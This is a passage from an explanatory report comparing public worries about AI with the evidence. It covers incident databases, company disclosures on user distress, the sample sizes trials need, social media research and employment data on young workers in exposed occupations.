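| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which include job losses and inequality, make up 18% of the risks that researchers name and 4% of the harms on record. Rao and colleagues argue that such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace to a cause and are less likely to make the news, and they don't conclude that researchers exaggerate the risks.

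That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the same gap would appear if the harms were rare. A risk's share of a list also doesn't measure its seriousness. Researchers may name a risk often because it is frightening, fashionable or easy to study. The sorting adds some error too. When researchers tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, it chose the same category as the people who had sorted it by hand 83% of the time. The socioeconomic category has only about 35 incidents, so a few mistakes would change its share noticeably, though probably not enough to close a gap of 14 points.

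The reverse gap is easier to interpret. Malicious use and misinformation got less attention from both developers and researchers than their share of recorded harms would suggest. Ordinary people seem to have been more alert to them, at least when prompted. Misinformation and scams were the top two concerns when Travis M. asked Americans to rate 16. But news coverage affects what gets into the database, so the share of scams and fakes, which make good stories, is probably too high, while the share of job losses is too low.

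### Why job loss hardly appears

Job loss is the public's most common worry in several surveys, but it is hard to record in a list of events, where each entry needs a date, a victim and a system to blame. Suppose a company with 100 customer service staff loses ten of them each year to retirement and other jobs, and stops replacing them when it introduces a chatbot. After three years, 30 of the 100 jobs have gone, but the company has not dismissed anyone. The people harmed are those it would otherwise have hired, and they don't know they were affected.

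Even an announced layoff is hard to classify. Managers may cite AI because investors would rather hear that than falling sales, or leave it out because staff would take it worse. Most entries in an incident database concern a system that made a mistake or a person who misused one, but workers can also lose their jobs to software that works as its maker promised.

Harm to the environment is also hard to record in incident databases, because no single question to a chatbot causes a measurable amount of it. A slow loss of thinking skills is similarly hard to record. Interviews can capture slightly more, because people can describe what they have seen without having to prove it, but far more of Anthropic's respondents expected job displacement than had seen it. The databases contain almost no job losses, but this isn't evidence that AI is not reducing employment, which has to be measured with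 labour statistics.

### Thirty-six cases in schools and workplaces

Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, compared worries with recorded incidents more directly. They listed 14 harms that might follow when an AI system uses personal data, such as bias, stereotyping, harassment and stress. They then asked 400 American college students how likely each harm was if an AI system inferred things about people, such as their personality or emotional state. Half the students considered a system that predicts who will drop out of a course, and half considered one that recommends job candidates.

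To test whether the list of 14 harms matched real events, the lead author searched the AI Incident Database for cases involving education or employment and found 36. The author assigned each case to as many harms as applied, and a colleague reviewed the result. All but one case fitted at least one harm, and the exception had too little information to classify. Invasion of privacy was the most common, with 12 cases, followed by violation of ethics (9), bias (8) and inaccurate decisions (8). Stress and harassment had 4 each. No case fitted inconsistency, meaning a system treats similar people differently.

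The students ranked the harms differently. For a dropout predictor that used demographic data, both men and women rated stereotyping as a much more likely harm than invasion of privacy. On a scale from −2 to 2, women rated stereotyping 1.26 and privacy 0.55, and men rated them 0.87 and 0.15. Women also rated inconsistency 1.04, higher than privacy, although it never appears among the incidents.

The difference is probably partly because outsiders can observe some harms more easily than others. Several of the privacy cases involved cameras or facial recognition in schools, which pupils and parents can see and journalists can photograph. To find inconsistency, an auditor would need to compare many decisions about similar people, and a rejected job applicant has access to only one.

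Matching 35 of 36 cases supports the list less than it seems to, because a category as broad as "violation of ethics" will fit almost any event that a volunteer thought worth submitting to a database of AI failures. The published results also name only 19 different incidents, so readers can't check how the researchers classified the other 16. The named employment cases still illustrate the point about jobs. They include Austrian and Polish systems for profiling unemployed people, Michigan's fraud detector and Workday's hiring software. In each case software judged or sorted people, and none involves a worker replaced by AI.

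### What companies disclose about their users

Rates of harm are hard to calculate from databases and surveys because only the companies know how often people use each product. The companies can also search conversations for signs of trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

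These figures describe distress among users, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. About one in twenty American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, and many of them use chatbots. Some will have told ChatGPT about feelings they already had, and it may have helped them or made things worse. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

Classification errors also matter here, as they do for the rarest concerns in Anthropic's interviews. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points, or two-thirds of the people counted. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a great deal. It also chose the definitions, and outsiders can't examine the conversations to check the results.

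Much of the gap between company figures and surveys comes from how they define harm. In Elon University's survey of AI companion users, 15% said their chatbot sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. That is more than 200 times the share of ChatGPT users OpenAI found with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The survey covered people who use chatbots for company or entertainment and asked them to judge for themselves whether they had ever felt this way, while OpenAI looked for signs of a medical emergency within one week. Many people could have an unsettling experience that neither they nor a doctor would call an illness.

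Companies disclose less about the rate of deliberate misuse. Their reports mostly describe cases they have caught. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Such reports help other companies recognise similar attacks, but they leave out attackers who escaped notice. A company that doubles the staff looking for misuse will probably find more of it, and could appear to have a more dangerous product than a competitor that doesn't look.

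## What it takes to connect a worry to a social outcome

Reports of harm show that AI has hurt particular people, but someone who says that a worry about AI has come true is usually claiming that a whole population has changed and that AI caused the change. Researchers can test this broader claim only if five conditions hold.

### Five conditions

Stephanie Stewart, the science teacher in Utah, worries about AI's effects on children. To check that worry, researchers have to choose something to measure, such as the test marks of pupils who use chatbots for homework. But Stewart may care as much about her pupils' friendships as about their marks, and good marks wouldn't show that their friendships were unharmed.

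Researchers then need to know each pupil's exposure. If they count many users as non-users, the two groups will look too similar, and a real effect will seem smaller than it is.

The third condition is a counterfactual, an estimate of what Utah's marks would have been without chatbots, because a new curriculum or more absences could also lower them. In a randomised trial, the pupils who don't get the chatbot supply the counterfactual. Where a trial is impossible, researchers can compare schools that adopted chatbots early with similar schools that adopted them later, although the early schools may differ in other ways.

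Enough time must also have passed. One term of marks can't show whether children who grow up with chatbots will reason less well as adults.

Finally, researchers have to look for the effect at the right level, whether that is individuals, a particular group or society as a whole. Suppose chatbots lower marks by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the marks are) for the fifth of pupils who struggle most and don't affect the rest. The average loss across all pupils is only 0.05 standard deviations, which is easy to overlook or dismiss.

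A worry that fails one of these conditions is untested, which doesn't make it wrong.

### How many people a trial needs

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations is small. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, it is 5 points. The number of people a trial needs in each of its two groups, or arms, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level, as in the margin of error. The 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power, meaning the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For d = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025 = 6,272, or about 6,300 people per arm.

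The formula is based on how much the averages of two arms differ by chance. With n people per arm, this difference typically varies by √(2/n) standard deviations. With 6,272 people per arm, that is 0.018, and an effect must be 2.8 times as large to be detected four times in five. Because the effect is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

A trial with 200 people in each arm can reliably detect only effects of 0.28 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were 0.05, such a trial would miss it more than nine times in ten. A finding of no significant effect in a small chatbot trial is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is harmless.

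Small effects can matter when many people experience them. Suppose researchers call the loneliest 10% of people severely lonely, and chatbots then make everyone 0.05 standard deviations lonelier. The share above the same cut-off would rise from 10% to about 10.9%. Among 100 million users, that is about 900,000 more severely lonely people.

About half of US adults already use chatbots, so half of a control group probably would too. If everyone in the other arm used one, the contrast between the arms would be about half as large, and the trial would need roughly four times as many people. Researchers can reduce the number needed by measuring people at the start and adjusting for those scores. If the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, the number falls by 64%, to about 2,300 per arm. A trial of only the struggling pupils who lose 0.25 standard deviations would need about 250 per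 arm.

### Harms too rare for a poll

If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a poll of 1,300 users would include about one victim, with a 27% chance of including none. If the product had a billion users, a million would be victims.

Careless answers would also outnumber real cases when the share is this small. If 1% of respondents ticked the wrong box, they would add 13 false cases to the one real case, and a larger poll would have proportionally more false cases.

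Rare harms are also hard to detect in trials. If one person in a thousand would suffer the harm anyway and the chatbot raised that to two, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the increase. Medical researchers often use a case-control study instead, in which they find several hundred people who have suffered the harm and similar people who haven't, then compare what the two groups had been exposed to beforehand. This design needs far fewer people, but it also needs reliable records of who used what.

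### Effects that reach everyone

A trial compares people who have a product with people who don't, so it cannot detect a harm that reaches both groups equally. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the campaign and research organisation AlgorithmWatch, raises the worry that Google's AI summaries will take away the web traffic that keeps publishers of reliable information going. If newspapers closed as a result, people who never read an AI summary would lose them too. Researchers who hid the summaries from a random half of users might find both halves equally well informed, even if both were worse informed than before.

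A trial can also make a harmful product look beneficial. A teenager who gives up social media alone may feel left out because her friends still arrange everything there. If the whole school gave it up, she might be happier than before. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found this pattern among American college students, many of whom wanted payment to leave TikTok by themselves but would have paid for everyone to leave together.

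Researchers can detect effects on a whole group by assigning whole groups, for example by giving a chatbot to some schools and not to others. Such a trial needs many more pupils than one that assigns pupils individually, because pupils in the same school resemble one another and each additional pupil adds less information. If a tenth of the variation in marks lies between schools and each school has 200 pupils, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The trial would then need about 131,000 pupils in some 655 schools per arm, instead of 6,272 pupils per arm. Even this trial couldn't detect effects that reach the whole country.

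### Worries that change the outcome

When people act on a worry, they can change whether it comes true. Before 2000, engineers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries that had spent far less also had few failures, so people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was small to begin with.

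Avoidance can have the same effect. Suppose one in a hundred teenagers would become dependent on chatbots, but worried parents keep half of all teenagers away from them. Researchers would then count half as many cases as the parents had feared. The worry would look exaggerated by a factor of two, even though the parents were right about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

A worry can also help cause the thing people fear. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Worry about deepfakes could work similarly, because someone who expects fakes everywhere may stop believing genuine recordings, and general distrust is a large part of what people fear from deepfakes. An employer who expects AI to replace trainees may stop hiring them before the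 software is ready.

Researchers can partly deal with feedback by comparing places that responded at different times. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits and restrictions on late-night use, to settle lawsuits over harm to young users. The agreement still needed a court's approval. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the British government expects similar protections for UK users. If the protections reach the UK a year later, researchers who can get the data could compare the two countries during that year. If teenagers' mental health improved at the same rate in both, the restrictions probably weren't the reason.

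### Teenagers and social media

The dispute behind that settlement is the closest precedent for worries about AI. Social media spread through a whole generation within a few years, the feared harms, such as depression and anxiety, can be measured, and more than a decade has passed. Researchers still disagree about whether the worry was borne out.

The *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) presents both sides. One chapter, *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), separates two questions. The "product safety question" is whether social media is reasonably safe for children and adolescents. The "historical trends question" is whether its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries.

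On safety, they present seven lines of evidence, including surveys of young people and the adults around them, internal company documents, studies that follow people over time, and experiments in which people cut down their use of social media. They consider the evidence of direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion overwhelming, and the evidence on depression and anxiety compelling. They argue that so many people suffer these harms that social media must also have affected national trends.

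The second step is harder to defend than the first, because a product can injure many people while other causes drive the national trend. Showing that the product drove the trend requires an estimate of what would have happened in whole countries without it. One way to look for such an estimate is to compare countries. In *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, the Happier Lives Institute writes that higher social media use in the United States seems to account for only a small part of the difference in wellbeing between the US and the UK. The institute adds that, except for Haidt and Rausch's chapter, most of the evidence in the report is correlational or concerns internet use more broadly.

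Young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report the highest wellbeing, higher than those who don't use it at all, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's announcement of its *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). A little social media may be good for people, or the few teenagers who don't use it may be unusual in other ways, perhaps because they are poorer or have fewer friends. Wellbeing is much lower among people who use it for seven hours or more a day, especially girls and young women, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. And if social media changed life for all teenagers, including those who rarely used it, comparing heavy and light users would understate the harm.

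Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three high-profile reports on teenagers and social media. The reports cited broadly similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources. Professional bodies in this field have also reached different conclusions and recommendations.

### Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020

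Better data doesn't necessarily end such disputes. Many people feared that the software choosing posts for users' feeds was dividing Americans politically. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on experiments with consenting users. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six papers from the project, published between July 2023 and December 2024.

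In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues randomly gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the algorithm's selection. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political polarisation and knowledge didn't change significantly over three months.

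Two related experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. In the other, they paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election, and the effects on polarisation were close to zero. Small samples can't explain these results. By the formula above, an experiment with 23,377 people in two equal arms can detect an effect as small as about 0.04 standard deviations.

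Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the experiments' comparison group was not always using Facebook's normal feed. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* raises a different objection, that the experiments didn't test whether a feed that rewards engagement encourages people to post divisive content. Politicians and publishers write for the algorithm that most of their audience uses. A few thousand people with a chronological feed still read posts written for everybody else's feed, so an individual-level trial would miss this effect however many people took part.

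The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* shows that effects can also build up over time. The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 21%, while its author had expected 8%. The post suggests a feedback loop in which people log in less, post less, receive fewer likes and then log in even less. If polarisation also takes years to build up, three months with a different feed might not undo it.

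These results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months has little effect on that person's politics. They are much weaker evidence about what American politics would be like if these feeds had never existed. A trial that took a chatbot away from a few thousand people for a month would have the same limits.

### Who can see the data

Meta's experiments were possible because Meta agreed to them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the academics' position as "independence by permission". The makers of chatbots and other deployed systems likewise control their products' usage records. Companies also constantly test changes on randomly chosen users, and these tests could give outside researchers ready-made comparison groups.

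Outsiders have lost much of the access they once had to social media data. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that a British expert taskforce still found significant barriers to access after gathering evidence for a year. Boutopoulou was the lead author of the taskforce's report, so her article and the report count as one source of evidence.

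The European Union has gone furthest in forcing companies to share data. Its Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers can apply directly to the company for data that is already public, but a national regulator must vet them before they can get internal data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees most of the large platforms, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

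*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller on the conditions for vetting. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, be free of commercial interests, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to minors or elections, and meet strict security standards. They must apply separately for each platform. The companies argued that their data was sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly, but Weller noted that the companies regularly sell such data themselves. Still, conversations with a chatbot can be far more private than social media posts, so some of these requirements are reasonable.

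So far the vetted route has produced no data. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of seven criteria. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said they had approved none by mid-September. AlgorithmWatch has applied for data on Google's AI summaries.

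The Commission brought a chatbot under these rules on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Whether it also covers ordinary chats that don't search the web is unsettled, though the two lawyers see a case for including them as a "related system". This matters because worries about loneliness and dependence are mostly about those chats. The public route would help little here, since most conversations are private.

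### What developers evaluate

Companies could also study the social effects of their own systems and publish the results, but they seldom do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released AI models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored their coverage of seven topics from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed account: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

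The gap is partly a result of the method. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, so those sources were bound to cover it, whereas they scored developers on all seven topics. The decline over time is more informative. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports (about 8%) mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and outsiders can't report on those conditions without information from the companies.

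Reuel and colleagues heard some of the reasons in ten interviews with developers. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid so as not to look bad. Others said there were no good methods for measuring several of the topics. The interviewees were not a representative group, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

Even a perfect score would leave most public worries untested. Reuel and colleagues deliberately covered only properties of the models and left out effects on people and society, such as trust, inequality and employment, because those depend on how people use a model after release. Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how often it produces stereotypes, but the developer must follow users afterwards to learn whether they become lonelier.

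One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only when doing so helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulation. From January 2027, the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess the risks that ChatGPT's search service poses to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, and to have independent auditors check its compliance.

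## Worry about jobs compared with employment data

Many more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 28% of all adults were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, which works out at about 41% of those who had a job.

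British workers gave similar answers in April 2026. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job, and 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI.

The share of Americans who expect fewer jobs is higher for ten years from now than for 20. The wording of the questions is the more likely reason, though some people may think employment will fall and then recover. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Among those who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

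The American surveys asked three different questions. Pew asked about the total number of jobs by about 2046, and Gallup by about 2036. Annenberg asked about the respondent's own job and gave no date. The total could stay the same while many people lost their jobs, if AI eliminated millions of jobs and created as many. It could also fall without anyone being dismissed, if employers stopped replacing people who leave.

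### How economists measure exposure

Payroll records don't show whether AI took a job, so economists compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little. They start with a list of each occupation's tasks, usually from O*NET, a US government database, and score each task for how much AI could help with it. In scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It counts half if that would require extra software built on the model. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks, of which eight count fully and six count half, scores (8 + 3) / 20 = 0.55.

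Researchers then rank the occupations by score and divide them into fifths. Software developers and bookkeeping clerks rank high, and cleaners and manual labourers rank low. They match the scores to employment records and compare how employment has changed in each fifth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate how employment in the more exposed ones would have changed without AI. This works only if employment in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is a strong assumption because exposed jobs are more often office jobs held by graduates.

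These scores estimate what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. Anthropic's Economic Index instead counts how often people use Claude for each task, and separates requests to do a task from requests to help the user do it.

### Young workers in the United States

The most closely watched study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP for firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

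The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

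The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost work. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten move from the exposed jobs to the others. Employment is now 90 and 110, so the exposed jobs are 18% behind, although everyone still has work. In the ADP data, exposed jobs made up about 57% of young people's employment in 2022, so an 11% fall in those jobs took about 6 points off the total, and growth in other jobs added back about 4. Total employment for the age group fell by about 2%, while it grew for every older group.

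Employers reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring in the United States rather than raising unemployment. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and overtime, hardly changed.

Two details make AI a more plausible cause than a general slowdown. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have Claude do the task for them, with no such pattern where they mostly use it as an aid. The fall was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most relative to their labour force, at about 19% in the most exposed fifth. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

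### France, Canada and call centers

French data also point to a fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' use of AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

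This doesn't mean that 75,000 jobs disappear each year, because fewer young people are also leaving. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If firms once hired 1,000 young people a year into exposed jobs and 1,000 left, they would now hire 720 and 770 would leave. The number employed would shrink by 50 a year, whereas it would shrink by 280 if 1,000 still left. Fewer people leaving may also explain some of the fall in hiring, since fewer posts become vacant. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

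Canadian researchers are more doubtful that AI is responsible. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever the level of exposure to AI. They couldn't tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less regardless of exposure, as they would in a weak economy.

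The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but that workers in exposed occupations have continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as others. The bank measured changes since 2019, so some of the added difficulty may have come before ChatGPT.

Call centers are an obvious place to look for job losses, because chatbots can answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. These eight readings overlap because each covers a full year, so they show one long decline and are not independent evidence of it.

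The Philippines, which handles calls for many foreign companies, doesn't fit this pattern. Its outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure includes information technology and other office services, while Revelio's covers the whole world, so the two figures can both be right. Companies may also be moving calls to cheaper countries. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who believes AI is helping the offshore industry expand. If so, AI could be part of the reason an American call center worker loses a job and a Filipino worker gains one.

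### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think AI is the wrong explanation for young Americans' difficulties in the job market. They point out that vacancies in occupations exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand.

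Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers only firms that ADP had served since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
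| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction and other occupations that suffer when rates rise tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to office jobs.

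Another objection is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs did rise by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, but it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took employment well below its 2018–2019 relative level. A correction could overshoot, though probably not for more than three years. Still, the earlier gain shows that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations can diverge without AI, which weakens the assumption behind the comparison.

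Education is the most serious difficulty, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. Whether to adjust depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If the reason is that AI is good at the textbook knowledge colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic disrupted students' education, or demand for graduates fell for another reason, the unadjusted gap includes effects that AI didn't cause.

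The ADP sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in the ADP data. It was 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that gap could be due to chance. The results were similar in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the government survey. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in exposed jobs in the government survey. Changes to how the Census Bureau weights that survey may explain part of the difference.

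There is therefore fairly strong evidence that young people find it harder to get a first job in office work exposed to AI. AI is probably one reason, but the 19% isn't an estimate of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

### What employers report

In principle, employers know why they cut jobs. In a King's College London survey of decision-makers at 506 British businesses with more than ten employees, 22% said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. The figure was 9% among small employers and 29% among large ones.

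The 22% is a share of companies, not jobs, so a company that dropped one trainee post counts the same as one that dismissed a thousand people. The survey also combines redundancies with reduced hiring, which affect different people. Large employers were more likely to have made cuts, so probably more than 22% of employees work for a company that has made them. Yet only 12% of employers thought AI was mainly replacing workers, while 56% thought it was mainly assisting them.

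In Canada, by contrast, almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to a Statistics Canada finding cited by Signal49. Most firms are small, though, and the remaining tenth or so is close to the 9% of small British employers that had made cuts. French firms expect more change than they have seen. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

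Employers' explanations aren't always reliable. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that some companies use AI as an excuse for redundancies that have other causes. Conversely, an employer that automates work gradually may not connect a smaller intake of trainees with AI.

### Whether the most worried are the most exposed

Worry about AI and exposure to it vary with education in fairly similar ways. In the British survey, 45% of graduate workers and 34% of other workers were worried about AI replacing their job. In the American data, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

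Among occupations that employ few graduates, however, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. Employment in these two groups of jobs also diverged for workers up to age 30. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks are among the exposed jobs that are hard to do from home. Workers without degrees may have less reason to worry on average, but those in clerical jobs could have as much reason as any graduate.

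Worry matches the employment data less closely by age. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in Pew's 2024 survey to 73% in 2026, level with people aged 30 to 64, as the gap in young people's employment widened. But in Gallup's survey, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected fewer jobs, compared with 75% of those aged 18 to 29, even though older workers have so far largely escaped the fall in employment. The older group may be thinking of their children, or of how hard it would be to find another job at their age, and the question was about the whole country rather than their own prospects.

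Politics affects even workers' worry about losing their job or hours to AI, the concern that should depend most on their own job. In the Annenberg figures, about 51% of working Democrats were worried, compared with 31% of working Republicans. Democrats are more likely to have degrees, which could explain some of this gap but is unlikely to explain all 20 points, since the British gap between graduates and other workers was only 11.

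Comparing worry with occupation would be the most direct test, but national polls rarely include enough people in any one job. Exposure scores can also miss the relevant risk. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, fears losing his job to driverless trucks, and a score based on what language models can do doesn't measure that risk.

The public is fairly well informed about entry-level jobs, the part of the market that has changed most. In the British survey, 48% knew that employers were advertising fewer of these jobs than in 2022. Only 10% thought AI was the main reason, and 31% blamed a combination of causes, which is close to what the studies support. Among university students, 19% named AI as the main reason.

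### What the data can test now

The worry about one's own job is the easiest of the three claims to check today. If AI were already taking many people's current jobs, workers exposed to AI would be leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. In the United States and France they are doing so less often, and the Canadian figures show no difference between exposed workers and others. The one exception is a study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed workers in California who have degrees.

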